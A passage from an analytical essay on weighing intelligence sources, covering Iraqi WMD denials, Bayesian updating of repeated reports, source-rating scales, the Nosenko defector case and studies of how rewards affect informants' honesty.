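The same habit of mind affected how agencies treated people who said that Iraq had no active weapons programs. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, US intelligence received new reports after 1998 that the weapons did not exist. They came from Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, and from Iraqi scientists whom the CIA had secretly approached.

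What Sabri said is in dispute. The Independent's *West 'ignored evidence from senior Iraqis' that WMDs did not exist* reports that the CIA's Paris station reached him through an intermediary several months before the war. Bill Murray, who headed the station, recalled Sabri conveying that Saddam intended to have chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but at that point "virtually had nothing", according to International Business Times' *Iraq*. Tyler Drumheller, then the CIA's chief of clandestine operations in Europe, gave a similar account. The Nation's *One More Insider Denounces Bush* quotes him as saying that officials were "enthusiastic" at first about having such a senior source but wanted intelligence "to fit into the policy".

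Three Republican senators disagreed in additional views attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). Washington Examiner's *Spook Spin* quotes them as writing that "not a single document related to this case" showed the source denying that Iraq had such programs. They wrote that the information so far indicated he had said Iraq did have them. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, UK intels 'ignored' WMD evidence in Iraq* reports that Sabri called the whole story "totally fabricated".

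Documents written at the time are usually better evidence than an officer's memory of them several years later, especially when the officer is defending his own work. But the senators warned that their inquiry was unfinished. The two sides may also have been summarising different parts of Sabri's account. NBC News reported in 2006 that he had spoken of poison gas left over from the Gulf War. A source who described old gas but no active biological program could be summarised as either confirming or denying that Iraq had weapons. Since Sabri communicated through an intermediary, even a complete file might not show what he himself said.

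There is less doubt about what Tahir Habbush, the head of Iraqi intelligence, told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He met a senior MI6 officer in Jordan in January 2003 and said Iraq had no active programs. Lord Butler, who led an official British review of the intelligence after the war, told the BBC his review had missed this report. In the BBC's *Iraq*, he said that when his team asked about it, they learned that MI6 had dismissed it as "something designed by Saddam to mislead".

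George Tenet, the CIA's director before the war, defended a similar judgement in a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2008). He said many Iraqi officials had denied, in public and in private, having such weapons, and that the CIA and its foreign colleagues thought the officials were "parroting the Baath party line" to delay an attack.

Tenet had a point. Habbush was far better placed than Curveball to know about secret programs, but as Saddam's intelligence chief he would very probably have denied that Iraq had weapons whether or not it did, particularly if he hoped to negotiate an end to the crisis. His denial was therefore only slight evidence that the weapons were gone, and several officials repeating the same government's line would not have added much. Sabri's message, if Murray recalled it correctly, deserved somewhat more weight, because a minister secretly in touch with the CIA had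 less reason to repeat the official story. But so few Iraqis knew about the destruction of the weapons that Sabri might have believed the official story without knowing whether it was true.

Agencies should have discounted exiles' accusations for the same reason. Opponents of Saddam who wanted foreign help had an interest in saying that he had weapons, whether he did or not. An analyst who dismisses predictable denials but accepts equally predictable accusations will conclude that the weapons exist, even if they don't.

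It was also a mistake to dismiss the denials as part of the deception without testing them. MI6 could have asked Habbush for something that would have been hard to supply if he was lying, such as private access to the people who had destroyed the biological agents in 1991. A refusal would have counted somewhat against him, and if he had agreed, inspectors could have checked what those people said.

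### Calculating what each report adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a starting probability with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any agency. Suppose that before hearing from any source, an analyst gives a 30% chance that a country has mobile biological laboratories. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43 to 1. A source then reports that the laboratories exist, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying 0.43 by 3 gives odds of 1.29 to 1. The analyst converts the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so 1.29 ÷ 2.29 gives 56%.

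If more reports of the same strength arrive and all of them are independent, the analyst multiplies by 3 each time.

| Independent reports | Odds that the laboratories exist | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 to 1 | 30% |
| One | 1.29 to 1 | 56% |
| Two | 3.86 to 1 | 79% |
| Three | 11.6 to 1 | 92% |
| Four | 34.7 to 1 | 97% |

Four modestly informative reports can thus make a doubtful claim look nearly certain. Suppose the analyst then finds that three of them are worthless, because one source made up his story, another has recanted and a third was repeating what the remaining source had told him. Their likelihood ratios fall to 1 and the probability drops to 56%. If the remaining source also made up his story, the probability returns to 30%.

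The probability that the laboratories exist does not fall to zero when a report of them proves fabricated. The fabrication is not evidence that they don't exist, and the analyst's reasons for the original 30% remain. But those reasons need checking too. US agencies became more worried about Iraq's biological weapons in 2000 because of Curveball's early reports. An analyst whose 2002 estimate started from that higher level of concern and then added Curveball's evidence would have counted him twice. Withdrawing his reports would have removed the added evidence but not their effect on the starting estimate.

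An analyst who treats many reports from one person as independent can get absurd results. Ten reports with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise the probability that the program exists from 30% to more than 99.99%. Yet if the source had invented the program, all ten would be false. Extra reports from one person may help test whether the story is consistent, but they cannot rule out that the person is lying.

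Analysts often suspect copying but cannot prove it. Suppose there is an even chance that a second source is repeating the first. If he is, he will make his report whether or not the laboratories exist. If he is not, he has a 60% chance of making it if they exist and a 20% chance if they do not. Averaging the two possibilities, the chance of his report is 80% if the laboratories exist and 60% if they do not, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33. The second report then raises the probability that the laboratories exist from 56% to 63%, compared with 79% if the source were certainly independent. Finding out whether the two sources have been in contact could therefore be more useful than a third report of the same kind.

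The calculation uses guessed numbers, and a common objection is that it only makes a guess look scientific. The guesses do affect the result. If each report had a ratio of 2, one report would give 46% and four would give 87%. With a ratio of 5, the figures would be 68% and 99.6%. With either ratio, the result depends heavily on whether there are really four independent sources, which investigators can often check. *From Unreliable Sources* replies that precise figures are unnecessary when the competing explanations are far enough apart. This works for two strangers who give the same seven-digit number, but much less well for a few vague reports about trucks. For vague evidence, the analyst should try a range of values and report how much the result changes.

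### Rating scales and structured methods

Intelligence services rarely attach likelihood ratios to reports. Since the 1940s many have used the Admiralty Code, which grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. A report from a usually reliable source that is probably true gets a B2. The table lists the labels in a US Army version from the 1970s. Beside each label is the average probability that army officers gave of a report being true when it had only that rating. These estimates come from an experiment in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975).

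| Source | Average | Information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | Not asked | 6: truth cannot be judged | Not asked |

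The 37 captains in the experiment disagreed widely, although their average answers look orderly. Their answers ranged from 40% to 80% for "fairly reliable" and from 70% to 100% for "confirmed by other sources". Individual captains were fairly consistent when they repeated the tasks two weeks later. The scale therefore works better for keeping one's own records than for telling someone else how good a report is.

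Army instructions required officers to rate the source and the information separately, but about three-quarters of the captains treated the two ratings as closely linked. Samet also describes an earlier army field exercise in which 87% of the rated reports had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone accounted for 74%, so the grades did little to help readers tell reports apart.

The code has a more serious weakness when applied to defectors. A defector who has never reported before has no record and should be graded F. Even a good record would prove little, because a hostile service can build one by supplying minor facts that are true before telling an important lie. Other sources must confirm information for it to get the top grade, 1, so anyone who mistakes circular reporting for confirmation will give an invented story that grade. In 1975, Samet asked how officers should rate a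 highly improbable report when a few sources confirm each other.

More recent work suggests that the wording of a question affects how people read the grades. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people without such expertise. The analysts thought that improbable information from a completely reliable source (A5) was less likely to be accurate than completely credible information from an unreliable source (E1). But when asked which report was more trustworthy, they favoured the A5 report. The experiment also tested how consistently people answered repeated questions. Earlier research had suggested that people were least consistent when the two grades clashed, but Kelly and colleagues found that this depended on how researchers scored inconsistency. On their measure, the analysts were least consistent when the grades matched.

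Agencies have also promoted methods for weighing all the evidence together. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. An analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst treats the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Analysts using this method on Curveball's claims would have had to list "he invented the trailers" as a possibility and ask whether the satellite images fitted that too.

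Karvetski and Mandel tested the method in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) and found that it did not help. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six imaginary cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades. About half the graduates used the method and the others worked without one.

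Before starting, the participants said how likely a claim with each grade was to be accurate. The researchers used these figures to calculate what each person should have concluded under Bayes' rule. In one of their examples, the background check gives a 75% chance that the suspect is a street artist. An informant who is right 55% of the time agrees, but one who is right 95% of the time disagrees. The odds start at 3 to 1. The weak informant multiplies them by 55/45 and the strong one divides them by 95/5, which leaves a 16% chance that the suspect is a street artist.

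Both groups picked the explanation favoured by their own figures only about 65% of the time. Their answers were also much too cautious, averaging only 13 percentage points away from 50% when they should have averaged 33 under Bayes' rule. The two probabilities they gave for each case should have added up to 100%, but they added up to between 113% and 121% on average.

The group using the method did no better on any of these measures. When the researchers repeated a case with the two explanations swapped, that group's answers shifted by an average of 22 points, against 18 in the other group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People using the method also gave weight to evidence that, by their own figures, favoured neither explanation.

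The participants were not intelligence officers and had only brief instructions, so trained analysts might do better. But Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts who used the method made less coherent and slightly less accurate judgments than colleagues who did not. The method may still help people think of alternative explanations, but these experiments did not test that because the researchers supplied the explanations.

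The method offers no protection against circular reporting. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using it tended to rate two pieces of evidence as fully independent even though one completely duplicated the other. Making the duplication more obvious strengthened this tendency. An analyst who uses such a table should therefore first trace each item to its origin, then put everything from one person in a single row.

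## Judging the source's motives

A source's motive weakens a claim only to the extent that it would lead the source to make the claim even if the claim were false. Wanting asylum gives a person a reason to reveal real secrets as well as to invent them. An investigator who dismisses every self-interested source will therefore reject many true accounts.

### What the sources wanted and what proved true

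The table compares Hussein Kamel and Curveball with four other cases. The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group, supplied one of the four sources on mobile laboratories. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, left Iraq in 1994 and became a well-known public witness in the United States. Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, senior scientists in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected in 1989 and 1992.

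| Source | What they wanted | Main claims | What others found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamel | Power in Iraq after Saddam Hussein, and to clear his own name | Iraq had destroyed its weapons on his orders and had not begun a crash nuclear project | The first was largely true and the second false |
| Curveball | Asylum in Germany and, by his own later account, the fall of the regime | Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories | False |
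| INC sources | The removal of Saddam. Some also wanted work or a new home | Iraq had mobile laboratories and a new nuclear site. Others described its army and security services | The main weapons claims were false or unsupported. Much of the military and security information was accurate |
| Hamza | The removal of Saddam, and a career in the United States | He had led Iraq's bomb design, and Iraq could have three nuclear weapons by 2005 | He had worked on the program, but former colleagues disputed his role. The program had ended in 1991 |
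| Pasechnik | By his own account, to stop working on weapons | A civilian Soviet organisation was hiding a huge biological weapons program | True |
| Alibek | By his own account, to leave weapons work. He later had a business interest in biodefence | He described the program's plants, their capacity and its work on smallpox and combined viruses | True about the organisation and its main plants. Some claims about viruses remain unresolved |

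Six cases are too few to show how often sources lie, and people remember these because the sources were unusually right or unusually wrong. But they contradict the simple rule that selfish sources lie and principled ones tell the truth.

Kamel was open about his ambitions. UNSCOM's note of the Amman interview records him saying that he would work against the regime, and that Iraq would return to its old policies if he stopped making public statements for three weeks. He also praised himself at length. He said the military industries had made five or six shells a day before his time, and were building 80 boats a day soon after he took over. He claimed to have had no part in the regime's "wrongdoings" and to have never smoked or drunk alcohol.

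These motives could explain almost any answer about the weapons. Kamel had a reason to say that Iraq still had them if he wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam, or that he had ordered their destruction if he wanted credit for disarming Iraq. He said he had ordered their destruction, and he was largely right. His denial of the crash nuclear project also protected his reputation, but it was false. An investigator who considered only his motives would have had reason to check both answers but could not have told which one to believe.

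### Pasechnik and Alibek

Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was working on biological weapons on an enormous scale, including antibiotic-resistant plague. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning such weapons.

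British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the visitors saw equipment, including a chamber for explosive tests, that was hard to reconcile with making vaccines. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the program had existed. His admission embarrassed his armed forces, and he knew about the program independently of the defector, Pasechnik. Pasechnik said he had come to hate the work, but investigators did not need to find out whether that was really why he left.

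As first deputy head of Biopreparat, Alibek had much wider access than Pasechnik. He wrote in *Biohazard* (1999), a memoir with the journalist Stephen Handelman, that visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991 had convinced him that the United States had no biological weapons program. He moved there in 1992.

Alibek's account, like Kamel's, needs to be divided into what others could confirm and what they could not. He said that a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. American specialists later visited the plant, which the United States paid to dismantle. They could confirm that it existed and was very large, but its capacity did not show how much anthrax it had made. Alibek also described the anthrax leak that killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. He blamed it on a missing air filter,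 which he knew about only from other people. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. Their evidence confirmed that the anthrax had come from the laboratory, but could not show what had gone wrong inside it.

Alibek's claims about Soviet attempts to combine smallpox with other viruses are his hardest to assess. Other scientists have doubted that such a combination would work, and nobody outside Russia has been able to inspect the relevant military laboratories. Alibek might have known about research that never succeeded, or repeated someone else's optimistic report.

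His incentives also changed. When American officials first questioned him in 1992, he needed them to find him useful. By the time he was a public figure, he was working for organisations that sought US government money for biodefence, which gave him a financial reason to emphasise the threat. An investigator should therefore record when he first made each claim. A frightening detail he added only after entering the biodefence business would need more checking than one he gave in 1992.

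Alibek's agreement with Pasechnik was weaker confirmation than it might seem. The two men had worked for the same organisation, and Alibek had helped deal with the consequences of Pasechnik's defection, so he had a good idea of what the British already knew. His most useful information was about plants and people Pasechnik had never dealt with.

### Khidir Hamza

Hamza had worked on Iraq's nuclear program, and he correctly described an important part of it that Kamel denied, the crash project that followed the invasion of Kuwait. But Iraq had already admitted to the project by the time he published his account.

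Hamza was much less reliable about his own importance and about what Iraq had done after he left. His memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker* (2000), presented him as a leader of the effort to design a bomb. Imad Khadduri, another scientist from the program, disputed this. In 1995, Kamel had also told the UN officials that Hamza was "always looking for promotions" and "could not deliver anything". Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA had just told Kamel that Hamza was "related to" the forged letter, without explaining how. Kamel had employed Hamza and could judge his work, but Kamel was also playing down the nuclear project that Hamza knew about. Kamel's opinion is a reason to check Hamza's job with other colleagues, but it isn't enough to establish what that job was.

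In July 2002 Hamza told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iraq had enough uranium to make three nuclear weapons by 2005. The claim was weak because he was not speaking from first-hand knowledge. He had been out of Iraq for eight years and attributed the amounts of uranium to German intelligence. An investigator could see this weakness without knowing his motives. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

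The defector's motives help explain which parts of his story were wrong. He gained attention because he had been close to the centre of the program and warned of a present danger, and he exaggerated both his closeness and the danger. He had less to gain from describing how Iraq had organised its laboratories in the 1980s.

### The Iraqi National Congress

Iraqi opposition groups formed the INC in 1992, under the exile politician Ahmad Chalabi, to overthrow Saddam. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress*, the State Department set up a program in March 2001 under which the INC collected information from a network of sources in Iraq. The group also introduced several defectors to US agencies.

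By 2002 the State Department doubted that the information was worth the money, and the Iraqi National Congress (INC) would not let department officials see the program's materials. The department decided to stop paying. But war was possible and the United States had few other sources in Iraq, so the White House kept the program going, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took it over that October.

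US officials knew what the Iraqi National Congress (INC) wanted. Senior Pentagon officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they believed every Iraqi opposition group had an agenda. Rockefeller (2006), in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, told the Senate that the intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned that hostile services had penetrated the INC and that it would use its relationship with the United States to promote its own aims. The Inspector General cited an assessment that Iran had penetrated the INC "like a sieve". But these general warnings were of little use in determining which of the INC's sources were telling the truth.

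The sources varied enormously. Orton (2019), in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*, summarised the Senate intelligence committee's account of them. Orton is sympathetic to the INC, but the summary includes its worst cases:

- Source One gave good information on military sites and conventional weapons. He told his questioners that he was unsure about possible weapons of mass destruction sites, but analysts' guesses then circulated as if he had made them himself.
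- Source Two, an Iraqi major, was the fabricator whose claim about mobile laboratories reached the October 2002 estimate. He had passed a polygraph test. The DIA believed that the INC had coached him.
- Source Four appeared in the press as an instructor at a terrorist training camp. He told the CIA and FBI that he had been an administrative officer there who supplied trainees with weapons and other necessities.
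- Source Five gave accurate telephone numbers for people around Saddam's family and passed a polygraph. He also said publicly that Osama bin Laden had met Saddam in Baghdad, a claim that no other evidence supports.
- Source Eighteen was supposed to be a nuclear engineer but could not discuss advanced physics, and he described kinds of reactor that do not exist. When a question flustered him he went to the bathroom, and he came back remembering something new. On one of these visits he seemed to be reading notes. The DIA broke off contact and issued no reports from him.

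All five sources had links to a group that wanted the United States to remove Saddam. Source One and Source Four nevertheless limited what they claimed to know, which made them less useful to anyone arguing for war. This was modest evidence in their favour, because a source trying to impress his audience would have been more likely to accept the larger role that others said he had played.

A desire for regime change could even encourage accuracy. The DIA found INC reporting "highly useful" for identifying Iraqi medical facilities so that US forces could avoid bombing them, and judged the group's information on Iraq's internal security largely accurate. Before the war, exiles who wanted an invasion could gain from exaggerating Iraq's weapons. Once the invasion was about to begin, they needed it to succeed, and wrong information about roads, troops or hospitals would have worked against them.

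A DIA study, reported in Democracy Now!'s *NYT* (2003), found that defectors connected to the INC had often invented or exaggerated their credentials, and that their information had little or no value. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspicion of Chalabi Deception Intensifies*, the group had also sent defectors with inaccurate or misleading information to at least seven European countries, which created a risk of circular reporting.

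### How much the INC influenced the case against Iraq

The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006). All seven Democrats on the committee and two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, voted for its conclusions. The Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, opposed them and said they were "misleading" and "not supported by the facts", according to Mazzetti (2006), in *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*.

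The majority concluded that the INC had tried to influence US policy by "providing false information through defectors" about Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. It also found that sources introduced by the INC had affected two key judgements in the October 2002 estimate, on mobile laboratories and on Iraq's nuclear program.

Kerr, in *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, wrote that the prewar intelligence estimate on Iraq included one defector's description of a new site that might belong to a revived nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group investigated the site after the invasion and found no sign of nuclear work. The CIA and DIA came to believe that the defector had never been there, although he said he had, and some officials suspected that someone else had given him the details.

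Roberts and four other Republicans replied that information from the INC and its defectors "played little role" in the agencies' judgements about Iraq's weapons. They thought the agencies would probably have reached the same conclusion about mobile laboratories without the INC source. They also saw no indication that the group's sources had deliberately given false information. The WMD Commission, as Orton quotes it, found that INC sources had "a minimal impact" on prewar assessments.

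The Republicans had a strong case that the false reports had little effect. Removing the INC source's single report on mobile laboratories would have left the estimate nearly unchanged, since Curveball had supplied almost all the others. But the majority could still fairly call using the report "a serious error", because there had already been a warning that the source was a fabricator. Senator Rockefeller's office (2006) went further in its press summary of the finding, calling the agencies' use of INC information in general a serious error. That is hard to reconcile with the accurate reports on hospitals and internal security.

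The Republicans were less convincing on deliberate deception. A false claim to have visited a nuclear site is hard to explain as an honest mistake, and Source Eighteen seems to have brought notes. But a defector can lie without instructions from the group that introduced him. To show that the INC organised the deception, investigators would need evidence of what its officers knew and what they told the defectors to say.

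The committee examined what the INC gave to intelligence agencies, which was only part of the group's possible influence. Kerr noted that a June 2002 INC memorandum named officials in the offices of the defense secretary and the vice president as recipients of the group's information. According to Rockefeller, the Republican majority voted down requests to investigate what went directly to the White House and the Pentagon. The claim that the INC had little influence is therefore much better supported for the intelligence estimate than for the decision to go to war.

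After Curveball's story collapsed, press reports described him as another INC source, partly because a close relative had links to the group. The WMD Commission found no connection between the INC and his reporting. The Senate majority said it had too little evidence to decide, Mazzetti reported. Curveball had enough reason to lie even if the INC was not involved.

### The Nosenko case

In the 1960s the CIA made the opposite mistake with Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Nosenko first approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964, ten weeks after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never used Oswald.

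The timing and the message were convenient for Moscow. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn, as did Tennent Bagley, one of Nosenko's handlers. The CIA confined Nosenko in April 1964 and interrogated him as a suspected plant. It held him for more than three years, much of that time in a concrete cell it had built for him. In 1968 the agency's Office of Security reviewed the case and judged him a genuine defector. The CIA later compensated him and employed him as a consultant.

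John Hart, a retired CIA officer, examined the affair in a 1976 internal study, part of which the CIA (2019) later released. Hart found that the agency had no explicit written criteria for judging whether a defector was genuine. Bagley often wrote about a technique he called "mirror reading", but Hart could not find a definition of it in thousands of pages.

Bagley and his colleagues could treat confirmation of Nosenko's information as a sign of deception. Nosenko had suggested that the CIA try to recruit two Soviet diplomats he knew, Vladimir Suslov in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Other sources had independently indicated that both men might be open to an approach. A CIA memorandum of July 1964 argued that the separate information about Suslov supported "our suspicion that he is being offered to us". If Nosenko's information had been wrong, the same officers could have used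 the error against him.

Hart wrote that this way of thinking "shattered the whole basis for confirmation", because any source who agreed with Nosenko might be part of the same Soviet plan. The CIA officers had used the idea of deception to reject a man they distrusted. Analysts made a similar mistake when they explained the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf as Iraqi deception to save a claim they believed.

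The CIA probably lost other sources because of the suspicion. Hart found that almost all of its best human sources on Soviet strategy between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, met so many obstacles that he had to write to the Queen and President Eisenhower before he could start working with British and American intelligence. But Hart did not have time to search the agency's case files for the wider damage, and the conclusion that the affair set intelligence work back by years rests largely on the opinions of senior officers. Hart said nobody knows how many more Soviet agents the CIA might have gained.

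An analyst could accept Nosenko as a real defector and still doubt some of what he said. In 1979 the House Select Committee on Assassinations concluded that he had lied about Oswald. He might have exaggerated his knowledge of Oswald's KGB file to make himself more valuable, a fairly ordinary reason for a genuine defector to lie.

### Heuer's five ways of judging deception

Richards Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) compares five ways of detecting a planted source, using the dispute over whether the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko was one. Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

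| Approach | Question | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Would the other side gain enough to attempt a deception? | The investigator has to say what the deception would be for | An imaginative analyst can find a motive in almost any case |
| Anomalies | Does the account contain contradictions or facts that do not fit? | It yields specific points to check | Honest people also forget, boast and misunderstand questions |
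| Litmus test | Does the account agree with a source already known to be sound? | It can settle the matter quickly if the standard really is sound | A bad standard makes true sources look false |
| Cost accounting | Has the source given away more than the other side would sacrifice? | It looks at real losses | Outsiders rarely know what the other side had already written off |
| Prediction | What should happen later if the source is a plant? | It states in advance what would count against the suspicion | It is slow, and believers can explain away a failed prediction |

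Bagley and his colleagues could name several motives for a Soviet deception. The KGB might have wanted to hide a link with Oswald, discredit Golitsyn or protect a spy inside the CIA. These suspicions were reasonable to investigate, but a motive did not show that the KGB had sent Nosenko.

The CIA also found that Nosenko had claimed a higher rank than he held. He had invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow, too, apparently to make the CIA accept his defection at once. A frightened defector might tell such lies for his own reasons, to make himself seem more important or his case more urgent, so they were only weak evidence of Soviet control. His questioners may have introduced some of the other contradictions. Hart's study lists mistranslation and the selective omission of data among the faults in the case against him.

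The CIA judged Nosenko mainly by comparing his account with Golitsyn's. Golitsyn was a poor choice of standard because nobody had established that his theories about the KGB were sound. Hart noted that the CIA never assessed Golitsyn psychologically, although it readily questioned Nosenko's state of mind. Checking one source's account against another's is useful only when the investigator has better evidence for the second source than for the first.

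The information Nosenko gave the United States suggested that he was a genuine defector. He had helped it find microphones in its Moscow embassy and had provided leads on Soviet spies in the West. A service does not readily give up working agents to make a false defector convincing. Sceptics replied that Golitsyn had already given enough information to endanger some of these spies, including John Vassall, a British naval clerk, so the KGB had lost little by letting Nosenko mention them again. To assess a particular lead, an investigator would need to know both how much its disclosure hurt the KGB and whether the KGB knew that the information was already compromised.

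Checking predictions against later evidence gave the clearest result, though only after years. If the KGB had sent Nosenko as part of a vast deception plan, more evidence of the plan should have appeared. According to the CIA study, analysts who reviewed the counterintelligence staff's files after Angleton left found that the material consistently failed to support his central claims. This is strong evidence against a vast deception, but weaker evidence against a limited one involving one man.

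Bagley never accepted the CIA's conclusion that Nosenko was a genuine defector. In *Spy Wars* (2007), he argued that the agency had explained away serious contradictions in Nosenko's story and that Nosenko was a KGB plant. Bagley knew the case in great detail, and the CIA's cruel treatment of Nosenko does not prove that Nosenko was honest. But Bagley was defending the most controversial decision of his career, and CIA officials had their own reason to close an embarrassing case. Most later assessments, including Heuer's, agree with the agency.

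Heuer's approaches help investigators judge whether a hostile state controls a source, not whether the source is truthful. Curveball would have done well on most of them. No intelligence service had sent him, and Iraq had no obvious reason to invent a weapons program that could provoke an invasion, but he could still lie on his own behalf.

### What rewards and protection do to the truth

A government that wants defectors may offer them money, asylum or protection from punishment. Researchers have studied how similar incentives affect people who report on others, though they have not run experiments on weapons scientists.

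Swanner, Beike and Cole (2010), in *Snitching, Lies and Computer Crashes*, ran two laboratory studies with 332 students. They staged a computer crash and asked some of the students to sign a statement about another person's part in it. In the second study, that person had either confessed to causing the crash or denied it. An incentive made students more likely to say that the person had confessed when this was false, but not when it was true.

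The students in the experiment had little to lose by signing, and they already knew what the other person had said. A real insider may be afraid to reveal something true, and a reward may overcome that fear. The students' position was closer to that of an informant whose interviewer is pressing for a particular answer than to that of an engineer deciding whether to report a secret laboratory.

Protection from dismissal can encourage both honest and dishonest reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory game in which employers could break the rules, employees could report them, and prosecutors decided whether to investigate. Some employees risked dismissal and could protect themselves by making a false report. When protection was easy to get, employees made more true reports and more false ones, and the false reports made prosecutors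 less responsive to reports. An asylum seeker who expects to be sent home is in a similar position if a story about secret weapons might let him stay.

Evidence from real fraud cases is more favourable to rewards. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. The law covers much of healthcare, because the government pays many medical bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. The researchers found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

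The industries also differ in other ways, so money may not explain the whole gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines changes in the financial incentive under the same law. When the incentive grew, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and a larger percentage of them won the government's support or ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted false accusations, that percentage should have fallen.

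The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers for original information only after it leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The whistleblower then receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A person who invents a fraud is unlikely to be paid, because investigators can examine accounts and the company can defend itself. The Iraqi National Congress, by contrast, received regular funding whether or not investigators had confirmed its defectors' claims.

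In the year to September 2024, the SEC received 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. The small number of awards does not show how many tips were false, because cases take years and a truthful tip may describe something too minor to pursue or something the SEC already knows.

Whether a reward is worthwhile depends on how well the authorities can check the reports it attracts. Suppose an agency would receive 10 true reports and 10 false ones without a reward, and 20 true and 30 false with one. The share of true reports falls from 50% to 40%, but the agency can discover twice as many real violations. The reward helps if the agency can check each report with little effort, but if it acts on reports without checking them, it will make three times as many mistakes.

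### Using motive to decide what to check

An investigator should ask what the source gains from each claim and whether they would gain as much if it were false. Claims that make the source more valuable need the strictest checks. These include claims to have held a senior job, to be the only witness or to know about an urgent threat. Hamza's warning about 2005 and Curveball's claim to have managed a mobile unit are examples. Claims that remove blame from the source, such as Kamel's denial of the crash nuclear project, need the same checks. The investigator should look for evidence of all these claims that does not depend on the source.

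Claims that harm the source's own interests deserve more weight, if the harm is real. Source Four made himself less interesting to journalists and the INC when he said he had only been an administrator. But a careful liar can admit a small fault to make a larger lie believable, and a source may not realise that an admission is damaging.

The investigator also has to consider what the source thinks the listener wants. An exile may expect American officials to welcome evidence of weapons, while a scientist seeking immunity may expect them to want a limited account that leaves him innocent. Interviewers can reduce this pressure by making asylum or protection depend on cooperation and honesty, not on how alarming the information is. They should also tell sources that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and will not jeopardize their asylum or protection.

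A source's motive cannot establish whether a claim is true. Kamel wanted credit, so he had a reason to say he had ordered the weapons destroyed whether or not he had. Only physical evidence, documents and other witnesses could show that his claim was largely true.

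## Checking the agencies that handle and report the source

The agencies that pass on a source's account have their own motives. An officer who finds a valuable source may win promotion, and an analyst who has relied on that source for years has reason to hope the story is true. An investigator who cannot meet the source should therefore ask much the same questions about each agency as about the source, starting with what it knew first-hand and what it stood to lose. Several officials had serious doubts about Curveball before the war. There is no evidence that any of these doubts reached Colin Powell before he described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

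### Germany's refusal to let the Americans question him

The BND told US officials that Curveball would refuse to speak to Americans and, several times, that he spoke no English. The US Defense Department official who met him in May 2000 for a medical check found that his English was excellent, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. This showed that the BND had given a false or mistaken reason for keeping him to itself, so US officials had good cause to ask for the real one. It was not evidence that Curveball was lying about Iraq.

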